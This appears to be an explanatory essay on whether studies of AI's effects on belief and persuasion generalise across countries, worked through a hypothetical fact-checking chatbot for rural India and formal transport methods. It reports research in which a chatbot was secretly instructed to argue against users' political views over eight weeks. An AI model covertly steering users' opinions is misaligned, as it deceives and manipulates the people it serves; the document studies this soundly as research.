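# When studies of AI's social effects apply in other countries and media systems

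## What it means to generalise a finding across countries

Most experiments on how artificial intelligence (AI) changes beliefs, trust and behaviour use online volunteers in the United States and Britain. Governments, charities and companies then apply the results in countries where people get their news in other ways and trust different institutions. To generalise a finding is to claim that it holds outside the study that produced it. Social scientists use the term external validity for how far a finding does hold elsewhere, and internal validity for whether the researchers got the right answer about their own participants. A study can have high internal validity and still be a poor guide to what happens in another country.

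Most of these studies are randomised experiments. Researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which receives the thing under test, or a control group, which receives nothing or a harmless substitute. Because assignment is random, the groups differ only by chance in age, politics and everything else, and these differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. Researchers can therefore attribute a later difference between the groups to the treatment. The difference between the two group averages is the average effect. For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers usually report it in percentage points, so a fall from 40% to 30% is a fall of 10 percentage points, though it is also a fall of a quarter. The choice of measure matters when countries start from different levels, because no treatment can lower belief in a rumour by 10 points where only 8% of people believe it.

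Suppose an American team builds a fact-checking chatbot. The team recruits 2,000 adults from an online panel of paid survey respondents and shows them all a false story about strangers kidnapping children nearby. Half then chat with the chatbot about the story, and it explains why the story is false. The other half chat with it about cooking. Afterwards, 40% of the cooking group and 30% of the fact-checking group think the story is probably true, so the average effect is a reduction of 10 percentage points. A charity reads the result and plans to offer the chatbot in Hindi on WhatsApp to villagers in rural north India, where such stories have spread on the app and people have reason to fear mob violence. The American panel is the source, meaning the population studied. The villagers are the target, meaning the population to which the charity wants to apply the result.

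The 10-point effect might be different in a village because of moderators and mediators. A moderator is a characteristic that makes an effect larger or smaller. If the chatbot lowered belief by 12 points among the three quarters of the panel with long experience of digital tools, and by 4 points among the rest, for an average of 10, then digital experience is a moderator. A mediator is a step through which the treatment affects the outcome, such as reading the chatbot's reply to the end or coming to doubt whoever sent the story. The charity needs to know about moderators because villagers may have less of the characteristic that made the chatbot more effective, and about mediators because a step that every panel member completed may rarely happen in a village.

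### Four ways a result can fail to carry over

A common complaint about a study is that it "lacks external validity". Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, argue that the complaint means little until someone names a target, since no experiment is valid for every purpose. They write the effect inside a study as

E_P [ Y(T = 1, c) − Y(T = 0, c) ]

Here Y(T = 1, c) is the outcome a person would have with the treatment in context c, Y(T = 0, c) is the outcome the same person would have without it, and E_P is the average over the study's participants, P. The effect that the charity cares about is

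E_P\* [ Y\*(T\* = 1, c\*) − Y\*(T\* = 0, c\*) ]

Each asterisk marks something that may differ in the target: the people, the treatment, the outcome or the context. For each, Egami and Hartman state an assumption under which the difference would not stop the finding from generalising.

The people in a study may differ from the people to whom its findings are applied. Members of a survey panel signed up to answer questionnaires on a screen, for example, while many villagers share a phone or read with difficulty. Such a difference does not prevent a finding from generalising if the treatment affects everyone equally, or if, among people with the same measured characteristics, those who joined the study respond as those who stayed out would have. Effects are similar across people more often than one might expect. Egami and Hartman point to survey experiments in which volunteers gave much the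 same estimates as nationally representative samples because the effects varied little from person to person. These comparisons support generalising from volunteers to others in the same country, but they are weaker evidence about a different country, where the range of people may be wider.

**Treatments.** The team paid the panel members to type in English to one version of a chatbot. The villagers would receive an offer in Hindi, on a phone, with no payment. Payment alone could change the result a good deal. *Towards the study of world misinformation* (Ronzani, 2025) describes a six-month experiment in South Africa in which Bowles and colleagues sent people fact-checks over WhatsApp. Few participants engaged with the fact-checks until the researchers offered modest payments. If one villager in five opened the chatbot and the other four were unaffected, a 10-point effect among users would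 average 2 points across everyone who received the offer.

**Outcomes.** A few minutes after the chat, the team asked panel members what they believed, but the charity wants villagers to stop forwarding the story and, above all, not to act on it. Researchers often have to measure a substitute for the outcome they care about. In one of Egami and Hartman's examples, a researcher in Zimbabwe who studied fear and dissent could not ethically measure attendance at opposition meetings, so she recorded whether people would wear a wristband with a pro-democracy slogan, and asked hypothetical questions. A substitute can change without much change in the real outcome. In the South African experiment, people grew more sceptical of false claims while their habits of checking and consuming news stayed largely the same.

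Even the same person might respond differently in another place. An American and a villager who both doubt a story about kidnappers may have very different expectations of what the police would do if it proved true. Egami and Hartman's practical test for telling a problem of context from a problem of people is whether the characteristic varies within the experiment. If some panel members get their news from family chat groups and others do not, the team can estimate the effect for each kind of member and adjust for the mix in the villages. But every panel member lives under American policing and media law, so no analysis of the panel can show what happens when those change.

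The charity's inference would hold if context mattered only through characteristics that somebody has measured, so that a villager and an American with the same values on all of them would respond alike. Egami and Hartman call this assumption the contextual exclusion restriction, and they stress that no way of randomising can make it true, so it has to rest on knowledge of the two places. Some researchers set out that knowledge in selection diagrams, which are causal diagrams that mark the mechanisms that may differ between the places.

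### Claiming a size and claiming a direction

The charity could claim that the chatbot will lower belief in the villages by about 10 points (effect-generalisation), or only that it will lower belief there (sign-generalisation). Egami and Hartman recommend effect-generalisation when someone must weigh costs against benefits, and sign-generalisation when researchers are testing a theory that predicts only a direction. They also consider sign-generalisation a reasonable fallback because it needs much weaker assumptions.

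Researchers can support a claim about an effect's direction by deliberately varying the people, treatments, outcomes or places and checking whether the direction stays the same. Bisgaard, another of Egami and Hartman's examples, studied how voters excuse or blame a governing party for economic news. He ran four experiments across the United States and Denmark, where voters assign credit for the economy differently, and found support for his hypotheses in all four. Both countries are wealthy democracies, so this is a narrow test that doesn't cover places such as a rural Indian district.

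Knowing only the direction of an effect may not be enough for the charity. A chatbot that lowers belief in a rumour by half a point and one that lowers it by 10 points have effects in the same direction, but probably only the second is worth a field team's time. The effect could also reverse in another country. A chatbot that repeats a rumour to refute it could introduce the rumour to people who had never heard it, and an American team that showed everybody the rumour beforehand could not have detected this.

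Researchers seldom analyse in print whether their findings generalise. Egami and Hartman reviewed the causal studies published from 2015 to 2019 in the *American Political Science Review*, a leading journal. Only 11% of the experimental studies and 13% of the observational ones contained a formal analysis of external validity in the main text, and none discussed the conditions under which generalising would be credible. A charity that needs such an analysis will usually have to do its own.

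### Trust and messaging apps are separate properties

Much of the difference between the American panel and the Indian village is in the media system, meaning how a country's news is produced, owned, regulated, distributed and trusted. People arguing about AI and misinformation often refer to low-trust settings and messaging-app settings, and often confuse the two. In a low-trust setting, most people distrust the news media, the government or the police, so the term is ambiguous unless the institution is named. In a messaging-app setting, much news and rumour reaches people through private chats and groups, outside the public feeds that a platform's software ranks.

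India illustrates why the distinction matters. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford, surveys online news users in 48 markets each year. According to the Reuters Institute's *India* page for 2026, 39% of Indian respondents trust the news overall, four points fewer than a year earlier. The average across all markets is 37%, the lowest in 11 years. India ranks eighteenth, so some thirty markets report trust no higher than India's. On this measure, the country that many writers treat as the model of a dangerous information environment is close to the middle of the table. (The other 61% include people who are undecided, so the figure does not show that most Indians distrust the news.)

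The same survey is less informative about messaging. It found that 47% of Indian respondents share news through social media, messaging apps or email, so the share who do so through messaging apps is at most 47%. The figure also leaves out people who receive forwarded stories but don't send any on.

| Measure, 2026 | Indian respondents | Average of all markets |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the news overall | 39% | 37% |
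| Use AI chatbots for news | 22% | 10% |
| Use podcasts for news | 17% | 11% |

The chatbot figures that the Reuters Institute discussed at the Indian launch of its report might encourage the charity, since they suggest an audience that is more used than most to asking chatbots about the news. But the respondents are mainly English speakers who follow news online, and the Institute warns that they do not represent the nation. They are probably more like the American panel than the villagers. A national average would be little better, because the charity needs data on trust, phone use and reading habits in the districts where it works.

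Treating the two properties separately changes what the charity looks for. If villagers distrust the organisation behind the chatbot, they may put little trust in its corrections, however they arrive. If rumours come from a brother-in-law in a family group, villagers may find it hard to contradict him, and high trust in newspapers would not remove that difficulty. A place can have either problem alone. Trust also varies between institutions. A villager may believe the television news but have no faith in the local police, and for a rumour about kidnappers, faith in the police plausibly matters more.

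### Where the research comes from

How well researchers can check whether a finding generalises depends on where they have done studies. Ronzani reports that more than 80% of research on misinformation takes place in the Global North, a loose term for the richer countries of North America, Europe and a few other regions. He takes the figure from two 2024 reviews. It covers misinformation studies in general, so it is at best a rough indication for experiments on AI, which use many of the same panels. It is also a share of research, not of knowledge, although Ronzani treats it as both in his conclusion. A few well-chosen trials in poorer countries could teach researchers more than many additional American ones.

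Study samples can be narrow within countries too. Online recruitment services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Prolific draw mostly on young, educated, urban people who are experienced with digital technology. Running the same study in more countries does not solve this problem if researchers recruit the same sort of person in each. Ronzani raises this point about an experiment by Arechar and colleagues (2023) in 16 countries on six continents. The experiment was an advance on single-country work, but its online convenience samples may have consisted partly of people who resemble Western participants.

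Narrow samples can hide a moderator. Sultan and colleagues (2024) pooled 31 studies and found that education made no significant difference to how well people tell true news from false. The studies sorted participants into secondary, undergraduate and graduate education. These categories leave out people who left school at eleven, who are common in much of rural India. The pooled result therefore doesn't rule out a large effect of schooling at levels the studies barely covered.

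Ronzani gives a reason to doubt that we can predict even the direction of the bias when we apply American results elsewhere, which we would need to know to discount them. People with little digital experience may be more vulnerable to false claims and so may gain more from help, but their inexperience may also keep them from using it. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between a text message and a chatbot.

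### Two rules that do not help

People tend to fall back on one of two rules when deciding whether a finding applies in another country. Evidence from India counts against the first, that people are the same everywhere, which would lead the charity to expect 10 points. Harjani and colleagues (2023) took a game that trains players to spot manipulation, which had worked in Western samples, and tested it in rural India. It did not significantly reduce belief in misinformation or willingness to share it. Badrinathan (2021) ran a field experiment in India on teaching people to check facts, which also failed to reduce belief in false claims.

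The record doesn't support telling the charity to ignore the American study because every country is different, either. Ronzani also cites work by Ali and Qazi in Pakistan, where educational interventions reduced vulnerability to misinformation, and an earlier trial in Zimbabwe, where simple WhatsApp messages lowered belief in COVID-19 myths in the short term. His main example of conflicting results is also less clear-cut than it seems. He contrasts Badrinathan's result in India with a success in the United States by Guess and colleagues (2020), but the title of their paper reports gains in both countries.

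The rule also has no natural limit. If India differs too much from America for a finding to apply in both, then Bihar may differ too much from Kerala, and this year from last year. Applied consistently, the rule would make every experiment useless outside the place and month in which it was run, including the charity's own. Deciding not to launch the chatbot also relies on a guess about what the chatbot would do.

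Neither rule requires anyone to look at how the treatment works, which is where the useful disagreements are. Panizza and colleagues (2025) offered two explanations for the failure of the game in India. Players may have had little practice with game-like apps, in regions where only one household in four is digitally literate, or the lesson may have relied on metaphors and analogies that are uncommon there. These explanations lead to different advice. If the interface was the obstacle, a chatbot inside WhatsApp, which villagers already use every day, might avoid it, and the American result would be somewhat more useful as a guide. Moving to WhatsApp would not help if the obstacle was the analogies, and the charity would have to rewrite what the chatbot tells people.

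## Writing down exactly what the original study measured

Before the charity can judge how the chatbot would work in a village, it needs an exact statement of what the American team found. "The chatbot lowers belief in rumours by 10 points" leaves out who the people were, how they came to use the chatbot, what the other group did instead, and how soon the team asked its questions. Changing any of these could change the number, even within the United States.

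One sentence with six blanks is enough:

> Among *these people*, *this exposure*, compared with *this alternative*, changed *this outcome* by *this much*, *this long* afterwards.

For the American experiment, the completed sentence would read: "Among 2,000 adults on a paid American online panel, a typed chat in English about a kidnapping story the team had just shown them, compared with a chat about cooking, lowered the share who thought the story was probably true from 40% to 30% a few minutes later." If "these people" includes the country and the year, the blanks cover Egami and Hartman's four dimensions of people, treatment, outcome and context. They also include the comparison and the delay, which are easy to leave out of a summary.

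The exposure needs the most detail, including whether people chose it, whether anyone paid them for it, and whether it actually happened. Participants in the American and British experiment in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) only imagined that a campaign's chatbot had contacted them, so their reactions may differ from those of people who had really been contacted by one.

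### One conversation, several numbers

The most extensive evidence on AI and political opinion comes from Britain. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three survey experiments on adults recruited through Prolific. They collected 76,977 sets of responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models, which was instructed to argue for one of 707 positions, and then rated the statements again. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

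In the first experiment, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 8.8 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Another group read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model and moved 6.1 points. When the researchers compared the two groups directly, the conversation came out 2.9 points ahead. The effect of the same conversations is therefore about 9 points when compared with no persuasive conversation, and about 3 points when compared with reading a message.

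A month after the conversation, its effect had fallen to 3.2 points, 36% of its original size. For a second conversation in the same experiment, on a wider set of issues, 42% remained. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reasonably describe this as durable change, since many effects of persuasion vanish sooner. But the effect of the written message was still 3.0 points, so the conversation's advantage had almost disappeared, though the margins of error allow for a difference of a point or so in either direction.

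The comparison the charity should carry over depends on what villagers would otherwise get. If they would get nothing, the larger number is relevant. If the charity already sends a written correction on WhatsApp, the gain from adding a chatbot is more like the 2.9 points, and a month later it may be close to zero.

A third kind of comparison is a neutral chat, such as the one about cooking. It removes the effects of chatting itself, such as goodwill towards a friendly machine or a wish to please the researchers, and leaves the effect of the content. This suits a researcher studying the content. The charity is choosing between a chatbot and no chatbot, so it would want to count some of the effects of chatting, though not the wish to please researchers, because there will be no researchers in the village.

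When a study compares AI with a human persuader, the effect can disappear. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies, mostly of people in English-speaking countries. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average, which lets researchers compare results from different scales.) This means that older models persuaded about as well as people did, not that AI does not persuade. Newer models do better. The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI models with human experts, with copying and pasting disabled so that the humans could not use AI text. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the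 models' lead over champion debaters and professional canvassers at about 5 points.

A study's result depends on the participants and the model as much as on the comparison. Across the later British experiments, conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points on average, but by 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed with the position. In the third experiment, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. The smallest model in the first experiment moved them by only 1.2. The exposure blank should therefore include the model version, and a charity that plans to save money by using a small model cannot rely on a large model's result.

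### Opinions and acts

The outcomes so far are opinions, but the charity cares more about what people do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both in two experiments on 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as child poverty or facial recognition, while the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. Saying yes in the survey did not count as signing; participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, agree to receive updates and click a button.

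The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also report their results in "percentage points", but they mean points on a 100-point scale of agreement, so their figures cannot be compared directly with the increases in signing. An average shift of 8.8 on that scale could come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a long way, and it does not mean that 8.8% of people changed sides.

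Opinions and actions both rose on average. In the second experiment, support for the petition increased by 0.15 standard deviations, and signatures increased too. But the versions of the conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither is detectably different from zero. Instructing the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that let the model combine all the strategies.

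Fifteen and eight data points are few. With eight, a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link could easily have gone unnoticed. The effects on signing in the second experiment also lay within 7.5 points of each other, which makes any correlation harder to detect. A more informative exploratory analysis found that opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already had, so changing minds and getting sympathisers to act seem to be different tasks.

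For the charity, a fall in belief may therefore be a poor guide to a fall in forwarding. The chatbot might change few minds and still persuade people who already doubted the story to stop passing it on, or it might lower belief among people who never forwarded anything. Signing a petition is also much easier than refusing to join a crowd, and participants signed minutes after the conversation, in a survey that paid them.

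### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues warned that people might not sustain such demanding political discussions outside a survey. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) made a similar point about turning persuasive ability into influence, and Tadepalli argued that strong study results had not translated into real-world persuasion. Days later, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) reported an experiment that measured both kinds of exposure in one sample.

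The researchers built a chatbot platform resembling commercial assistants, with web search and a voice mode, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand of those invited enrolled (4,423 people), and they were more Democratic and more likely to vote than the electorate. After participants had spent at least four weeks getting used to the platform, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks, starting on 5 August 2026.

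The covert group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The instruction limited these arguments to one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. The control group (1,106 people) and the overt group (632 people) used the same chatbot without the instruction. In the final survey, the overt group had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while the other two groups chatted with a chatbot about autumn. The researchers paid everyone $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, and people chose what to talk about.

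The outcome measure was three questions about basic income, which 2,566 people answered in the final survey. The table shows the results alongside those of the British studies.

| Source | People | Exposure | Compared with | Outcome | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | British adults on Prolific, 2024–25 | One assigned chat with GPT-4o about a policy | No persuasive chat | Agreement, 0 to 100 | At once | 8.8 points |
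| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | The same | The same | A 200-word AI message | The same | At once | 2.9 points |
| Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues | British adults on Prolific, 2026 | One assigned chat about a petition | A neutral chat | Signing with name and email | At once | 19.7 more people in 100 |
| Velez and colleagues | American registered voters, 2026 | One assigned, overt chat about basic income | A chat about autumn | Three-question scale | At once | 0.36 standard deviations |
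| Velez and colleagues | The same | Eight weeks' use of a chatbot with a hidden instruction | The same chatbot without it | The same | End of the eight weeks | 0.034 standard deviations |

(A study in several countries needs one row for each. The experiments on American, Canadian and Polish voters that Tadepalli mentions would take three.)

The last two rows concern the same pool of voters in the same country, answering the same questions about the same policy, but one effect is about ten times the other. Velez and colleagues also treated the question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote. The overt conversation shifted 21 voters in 100 towards the chatbot's side. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted one in 100, with a margin of error running from 1.6 away from the chatbot's side to 3.7 towards it. During those eight weeks, seven weekly surveys asked one of the three questions. The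 weekly estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations. None was distinguishable from zero, and they showed no clear growth over time.

A result may therefore not apply to ordinary use, even in the country where the study was done. If the charity went straight to comparing America and India, it would miss the gap between the study and ordinary use, which could be larger than any difference between the two countries.

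Dividing every survey result by ten would be a mistake, though, because the two exposures differed in whether they were overt or hidden, whether they were a whole conversation or a passing remark, and whether they came minutes or possibly weeks before the questions. The charity is planning something closer to an open offer to discuss basic income that people are free to ignore, and nobody in the experiment received such an offer.

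Before the main experiment, the same team tested the platform's two AI models in single conversations about basic income with people on Prolific, an online panel. Opinions moved by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other, compared with 0.36 among the registered voters in the overt conversation. The settings were not identical, since the voters had spent months with the platform, but the comparison suggests that results from an online panel may be too high even for other Americans.

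### How much of the gap comes from low exposure

One objection to the field result is that the chatbot may have had little effect only because few people heard its argument. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered a mention, though the researchers had expected nearly everyone to. They therefore added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, in all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered at least one mention. The researchers estimated that reaching that share without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

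Velez and colleagues estimated what the effect would have been among the people whom the argument reached. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected opinions only through such conversations, the effect on the people reached is the average effect divided by that share:

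0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. So failing to reach people explains a factor of about two in the roughly tenfold gap, and something else explains the remaining factor of five.

Timing probably explains part of it. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, twice as large. The evidence is weak, because the researchers ran this analysis after the fact and people's own use of the chatbot determined who was in the subgroup. With a seven-day window, the estimate falls to 0.087. Still, the pattern fits the British finding that well over half of a conversation's effect fades within a month.

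The rest probably comes from how little the chatbot said. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences naming basic income came to 54 words, against 212 in the overt one. A test on another subject supports this explanation. Before the main experiment, the researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly instructed it to give half of them a favourable account and the other half a balanced one. Opinions differed by 0.17 standard deviations that week and by 0.10 three weeks later, and by the final survey the difference was no longer detectable. A hidden instruction can evidently persuade when the subject is certain to come up and the conversation is about it. (Here, too, the comparison matters, since the balanced account may itself have moved opinions.)

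Another analysis counts against the idea that more contact would have closed the gap. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the first group was no more persuaded than the second. The result suggests that a second passing remark adds little to the first. Because both averages are small, it doesn't show what effect twenty would have.

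The objection is therefore partly right. Low exposure explains the smaller part of the gap if exposure means encountering the argument at all, but it may explain most of the gap if exposure means a sustained conversation about the subject. In either sense, exposure was low because people could use the chatbot as they liked. Anyone who wants to persuade people through a general-purpose chatbot faces the same problem. Velez and colleagues found that even though the chatbot pushed only gently, people in the covert group were more likely than the control group to feel that it was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it.

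Other features of the experiment make it hard to tell whether its effect would be larger or smaller elsewhere. The researchers chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to chat, both of which should have helped the chatbot. But they gave it a deliberately restrained instruction and did not train the models to be more persuasive, as a determined company could. They also cancelled a follow-up survey, planned for four weeks later, because the first effect was so small, so the experiment gives no evidence on how long either effect on views of basic income lasts.

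The study gives only a hint about whether the effect depends on trust in the platform, which the charity might hope to learn. The covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 among those who did not, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The charity now needs two versions of its sentence, one for villagers who hold a whole conversation with the chatbot and one for everyone who receives the offer. The American panel helps only with the first. For the second, the charity has to find out how many villagers would open the chatbot, how long they would stay, and whether they would include the people who believe the rumour.

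## Drawing what differs between two countries

The villages differ from the American panel in language, schooling, trust and policing, among other things. Listing these differences doesn't show which ones would change the chatbot's effect, or what the charity should measure to allow for them. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives a method for working out both. Researchers draw a diagram of the causes and effects behind a result and mark where the target population may differ. They then check whether the source experiment and surveys of the target population provide enough information to calculate the effect there. If so, the effect is transportable, and the method gives a formula for it.

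### Arrows, and what it means to intervene

A causal diagram consists of variables and arrows, each arrow running from a cause to something it directly affects. For the charity, the variables are the offer of the chatbot, use of it (meaning a whole conversation about the kidnapping story), trust in the sender of the story, digital experience, the quality of the model in the local language, belief in the story, and forwarding it. One reasonable way to draw the arrows is:

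- offer → use
- digital experience → use, belief
- trust in the sender → use, belief, forwarding
- quality of the model → use, belief
- use → belief, forwarding
- belief → forwarding

An arrow doesn't show how large an effect is, whether it is positive or negative, or whether one cause changes the effect of another. Digital experience and use both have arrows to belief, so the diagram allows for the possibility that a conversation lowers belief more among people with more digital experience.

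Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one. By drawing no arrow from the offer straight to belief, the charity assumes that an offer changes nobody's mind unless the person takes it up. It drew the arrow from use to forwarding because a chatbot might stop people forwarding a story they still believe, much as opinions and signatures did not change together in the British petition experiments.

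Suppose a similar chatbot had been available in some district for a year, and a survey there found that 15% of its users believed the story, against 40% of everyone else. The 25-point gap can't be taken as the chatbot's effect, because people who already doubt such stories may be more likely to look for a fact-checker. Statisticians write P(y | x) for the probability of outcome y among people who happen to have x, which here is 15%. Pearl and Bareinboim write P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y if everyone were given x, whatever they would have chosen.

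On the diagram, do(x) means deleting every arrow into x, setting x to the chosen value and keeping the other arrows. Random assignment does the same thing. When the American team told some panel members to chat about the story, neither trust nor digital experience affected who did. An experiment therefore estimates P(y | do(x)), while a survey estimates P(y | x), which can be very different.

### Marking where the countries may differ

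To compare two countries, Pearl and Bareinboim add selection nodes, drawn as squares labelled S, to the diagram. A selection node points to a variable whose mechanism, the process that determines its value from its causes, may differ between source and target. A node pointing to digital experience stands for whatever gives villagers less of it than panel members. The charity can add this node even if it only suspects a difference and doesn't know the cause. The diagram with these nodes is called a selection diagram.

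The variables without nodes matter most. Leaving a node off a variable means claiming that its causes affect it in the same way in both countries. A cautious charity could put a node on every variable, but then the American experiment would be no help, and the charity would have to work out the effect from Indian data alone.

The charity next traces paths from each selection node to the outcome, following arrows in either direction. It can block a path by holding one of the path's variables fixed, which means comparing only people with the same value of that variable. This works if the variable passes an influence along the path or is a common cause of its two neighbours. But if the arrows on both sides point into the variable, the path is already blocked, and holding the variable fixed opens it. Pearl and Bareinboim explain this with two coins. Normally you can't predict one toss from the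 other, but once you know that at least one coin landed tails, a head on the first means a tail on the second.

A set of characteristics that people had before the treatment is a sufficient adjustment set if, after deleting the arrows into the treatment, holding the set and the treatment fixed blocks every path from every selection node to the outcome. (Pearl and Bareinboim call such a set S-admissible.) Writing z for a combination of these characteristics and marking the target with an asterisk, the effect then follows from the basic transport formula:

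P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

The probability of outcome y if everyone in the target population received treatment x is a weighted average over the groups z. Each group's probability of y, measured among its members who received x in the source experiment, is weighted by the group's share of the target population. The probabilities come from the American experiment and the shares from an Indian survey, so nobody has to run an experiment in India. The average effect is the result for the chatbot minus the result for the control condition.

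Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to use in New York, where people are older. If the cities differ only in whatever determines their age distributions, age is a sufficient set, and the formula weights the effect in each Los Angeles age group by that group's share of New York's population.

### One selection node at a time

The first case is the effect of a whole conversation on belief, with use as the treatment. A selection node on digital experience leaves one open path, which runs from the node through digital experience to belief. Holding digital experience fixed blocks that path, so the effect carries over. The charity must measure the share of Indian villagers at each level of experience, using the same questions that the American team put to its panel. If the team never asked those questions, the American study lacks the data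 needed to carry the effect over.

The charity also suspects that trust in the sender differs, so it adds a node there. The sufficient set is now digital experience and trust. The charity needs the share of Indian villagers with each combination of the two, not just a separate average for each, because the least experienced villagers may also be the most trusting, and the chatbot may work differently on them. It also has to ask about trust before the conversation, since the chatbot might make people doubt whoever sent them the story. Weighting by P\*(z) is right only for characteristics that the treatment cannot change.

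Drawing this node shows a gap in the American study. The team showed panel members the story directly, whereas a villager may get it from a brother-in-law. Nobody on the panel heard it from a relative, so the formula has no American number for the group that matters most. To fill the gap, the team would have to repeat the experiment with a story that seems to come from family.

Using a stand-in for digital experience, such as smartphone ownership, could mislead the charity. In another version of the Los Angeles example, age changes the effect, but researchers recorded only language skills, which depend on age and differ between the cities. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but acquire their skills younger, the trial's result applies to New York unchanged, and adjusting for skills would make it wrong. If New Yorkers differ in age, the result does not apply unchanged. The data on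 skills can look identical in both cases, so researchers need to know why the skills differ to choose the right calculation. Similarly, a villager without her own phone may have used her family's for years, while an American without one may have hardly any digital experience, so grouping people by phone ownership can treat unlike people as alike.

A node on the quality of the model raises a different problem. Digital experience, trust and quality together are still a sufficient set in theory. But every panel member typed English to the same version of the chatbot, so the American data don't show how a chatbot that makes the mistakes this one makes in Hindi would affect belief. Native speakers could rate its Hindi replies, so the charity would know what quality villagers would get, but the ratings wouldn't show how conversations of that quality affect belief. The American team could test that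 by randomly assigning panel members to better and worse versions, including one as clumsy as the chatbot is in Hindi.

The charity could also borrow the missing number from a third place. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains that the factors in one transport formula may come from different populations. In one of its examples, neither source supplies every factor, but observations from one and an experiment from the other together give the effect in the target. An experiment among Hindi speakers in Delhi might supply the charity's missing number, provided that conversations of a given quality affect belief in Delhi as they do in the villages. The usual practice is to average all the available studies without any such condition, which Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, describes as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas".

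### A difference between the offer and the belief

If villagers differ from Americans in how readily they start a conversation with a chatbot, the diagram needs a selection node on use. This difference doesn't change the effect of a conversation, because do(use) deletes every arrow into use, including the one from the node. But the charity also wants to know how offering the chatbot to everybody would affect belief, and use mediates that effect.

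Pearl and Bareinboim treat this case with a medical example, in which a treatment acts partly through a biological marker and people in the new population are more or less susceptible to the treatment's effect on that marker. The basic formula is wrong here. It would weight by P\*(z), which in the villages is the share of people who use the chatbot now, and that share is zero. The weights have to be the shares that would follow from the treatment:

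P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | x)

Here z is the mediator, and P\*(z | x) is the share of people with treatment x in the target who are at each level of z.

The formula holds under two conditions. First, holding the treatment and the mediator fixed must block every path from the selection nodes to the outcome. Second, no hidden cause in the target may affect both the treatment and the mediator, because observational data could then misstate the treatment's effect on the mediator. If the second condition fails, Pearl and Bareinboim suggest a further experiment in the target to estimate P\*(z | do(x)) directly.

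The charity needs that experiment anyway, because no villager has yet had the offer, so nobody can observe P\*(z | x). The experiment can be a small pilot in which the charity makes the offer to some villagers and records who goes on to have the conversation, without asking anyone what they believe. The charity can then take the expected level of belief from the American chatbot group for villagers who take up the offer, and from the American control group for those who ignore it. It can use the control group this way because the diagram has no arrow directly from the offer to belief.

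Digital experience and trust complicate the pilot because each affects both use and belief. Arrows from the selection node and from experience and trust all point to use, so holding use fixed opens paths from the node to belief through experience and through trust. The charity can block these paths by holding experience and trust fixed too, so it has to record take-up separately for each combination of experience and trust levels.

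### Where no formula exists

The charity cannot close such a path if nobody measured the variable on it. Suppose villagers who are suspicious of any dramatic story are more likely to open a fact-checking chatbot and less likely to believe the rumour to begin with. Suppose also that one villager in five has the conversation in the pilot. If these are ordinary villagers, the offer lowers belief by 2 points on average, as calculated earlier, but if they had all already dismissed the story, the average effect is zero. The pilot would show the same uptake in both cases.

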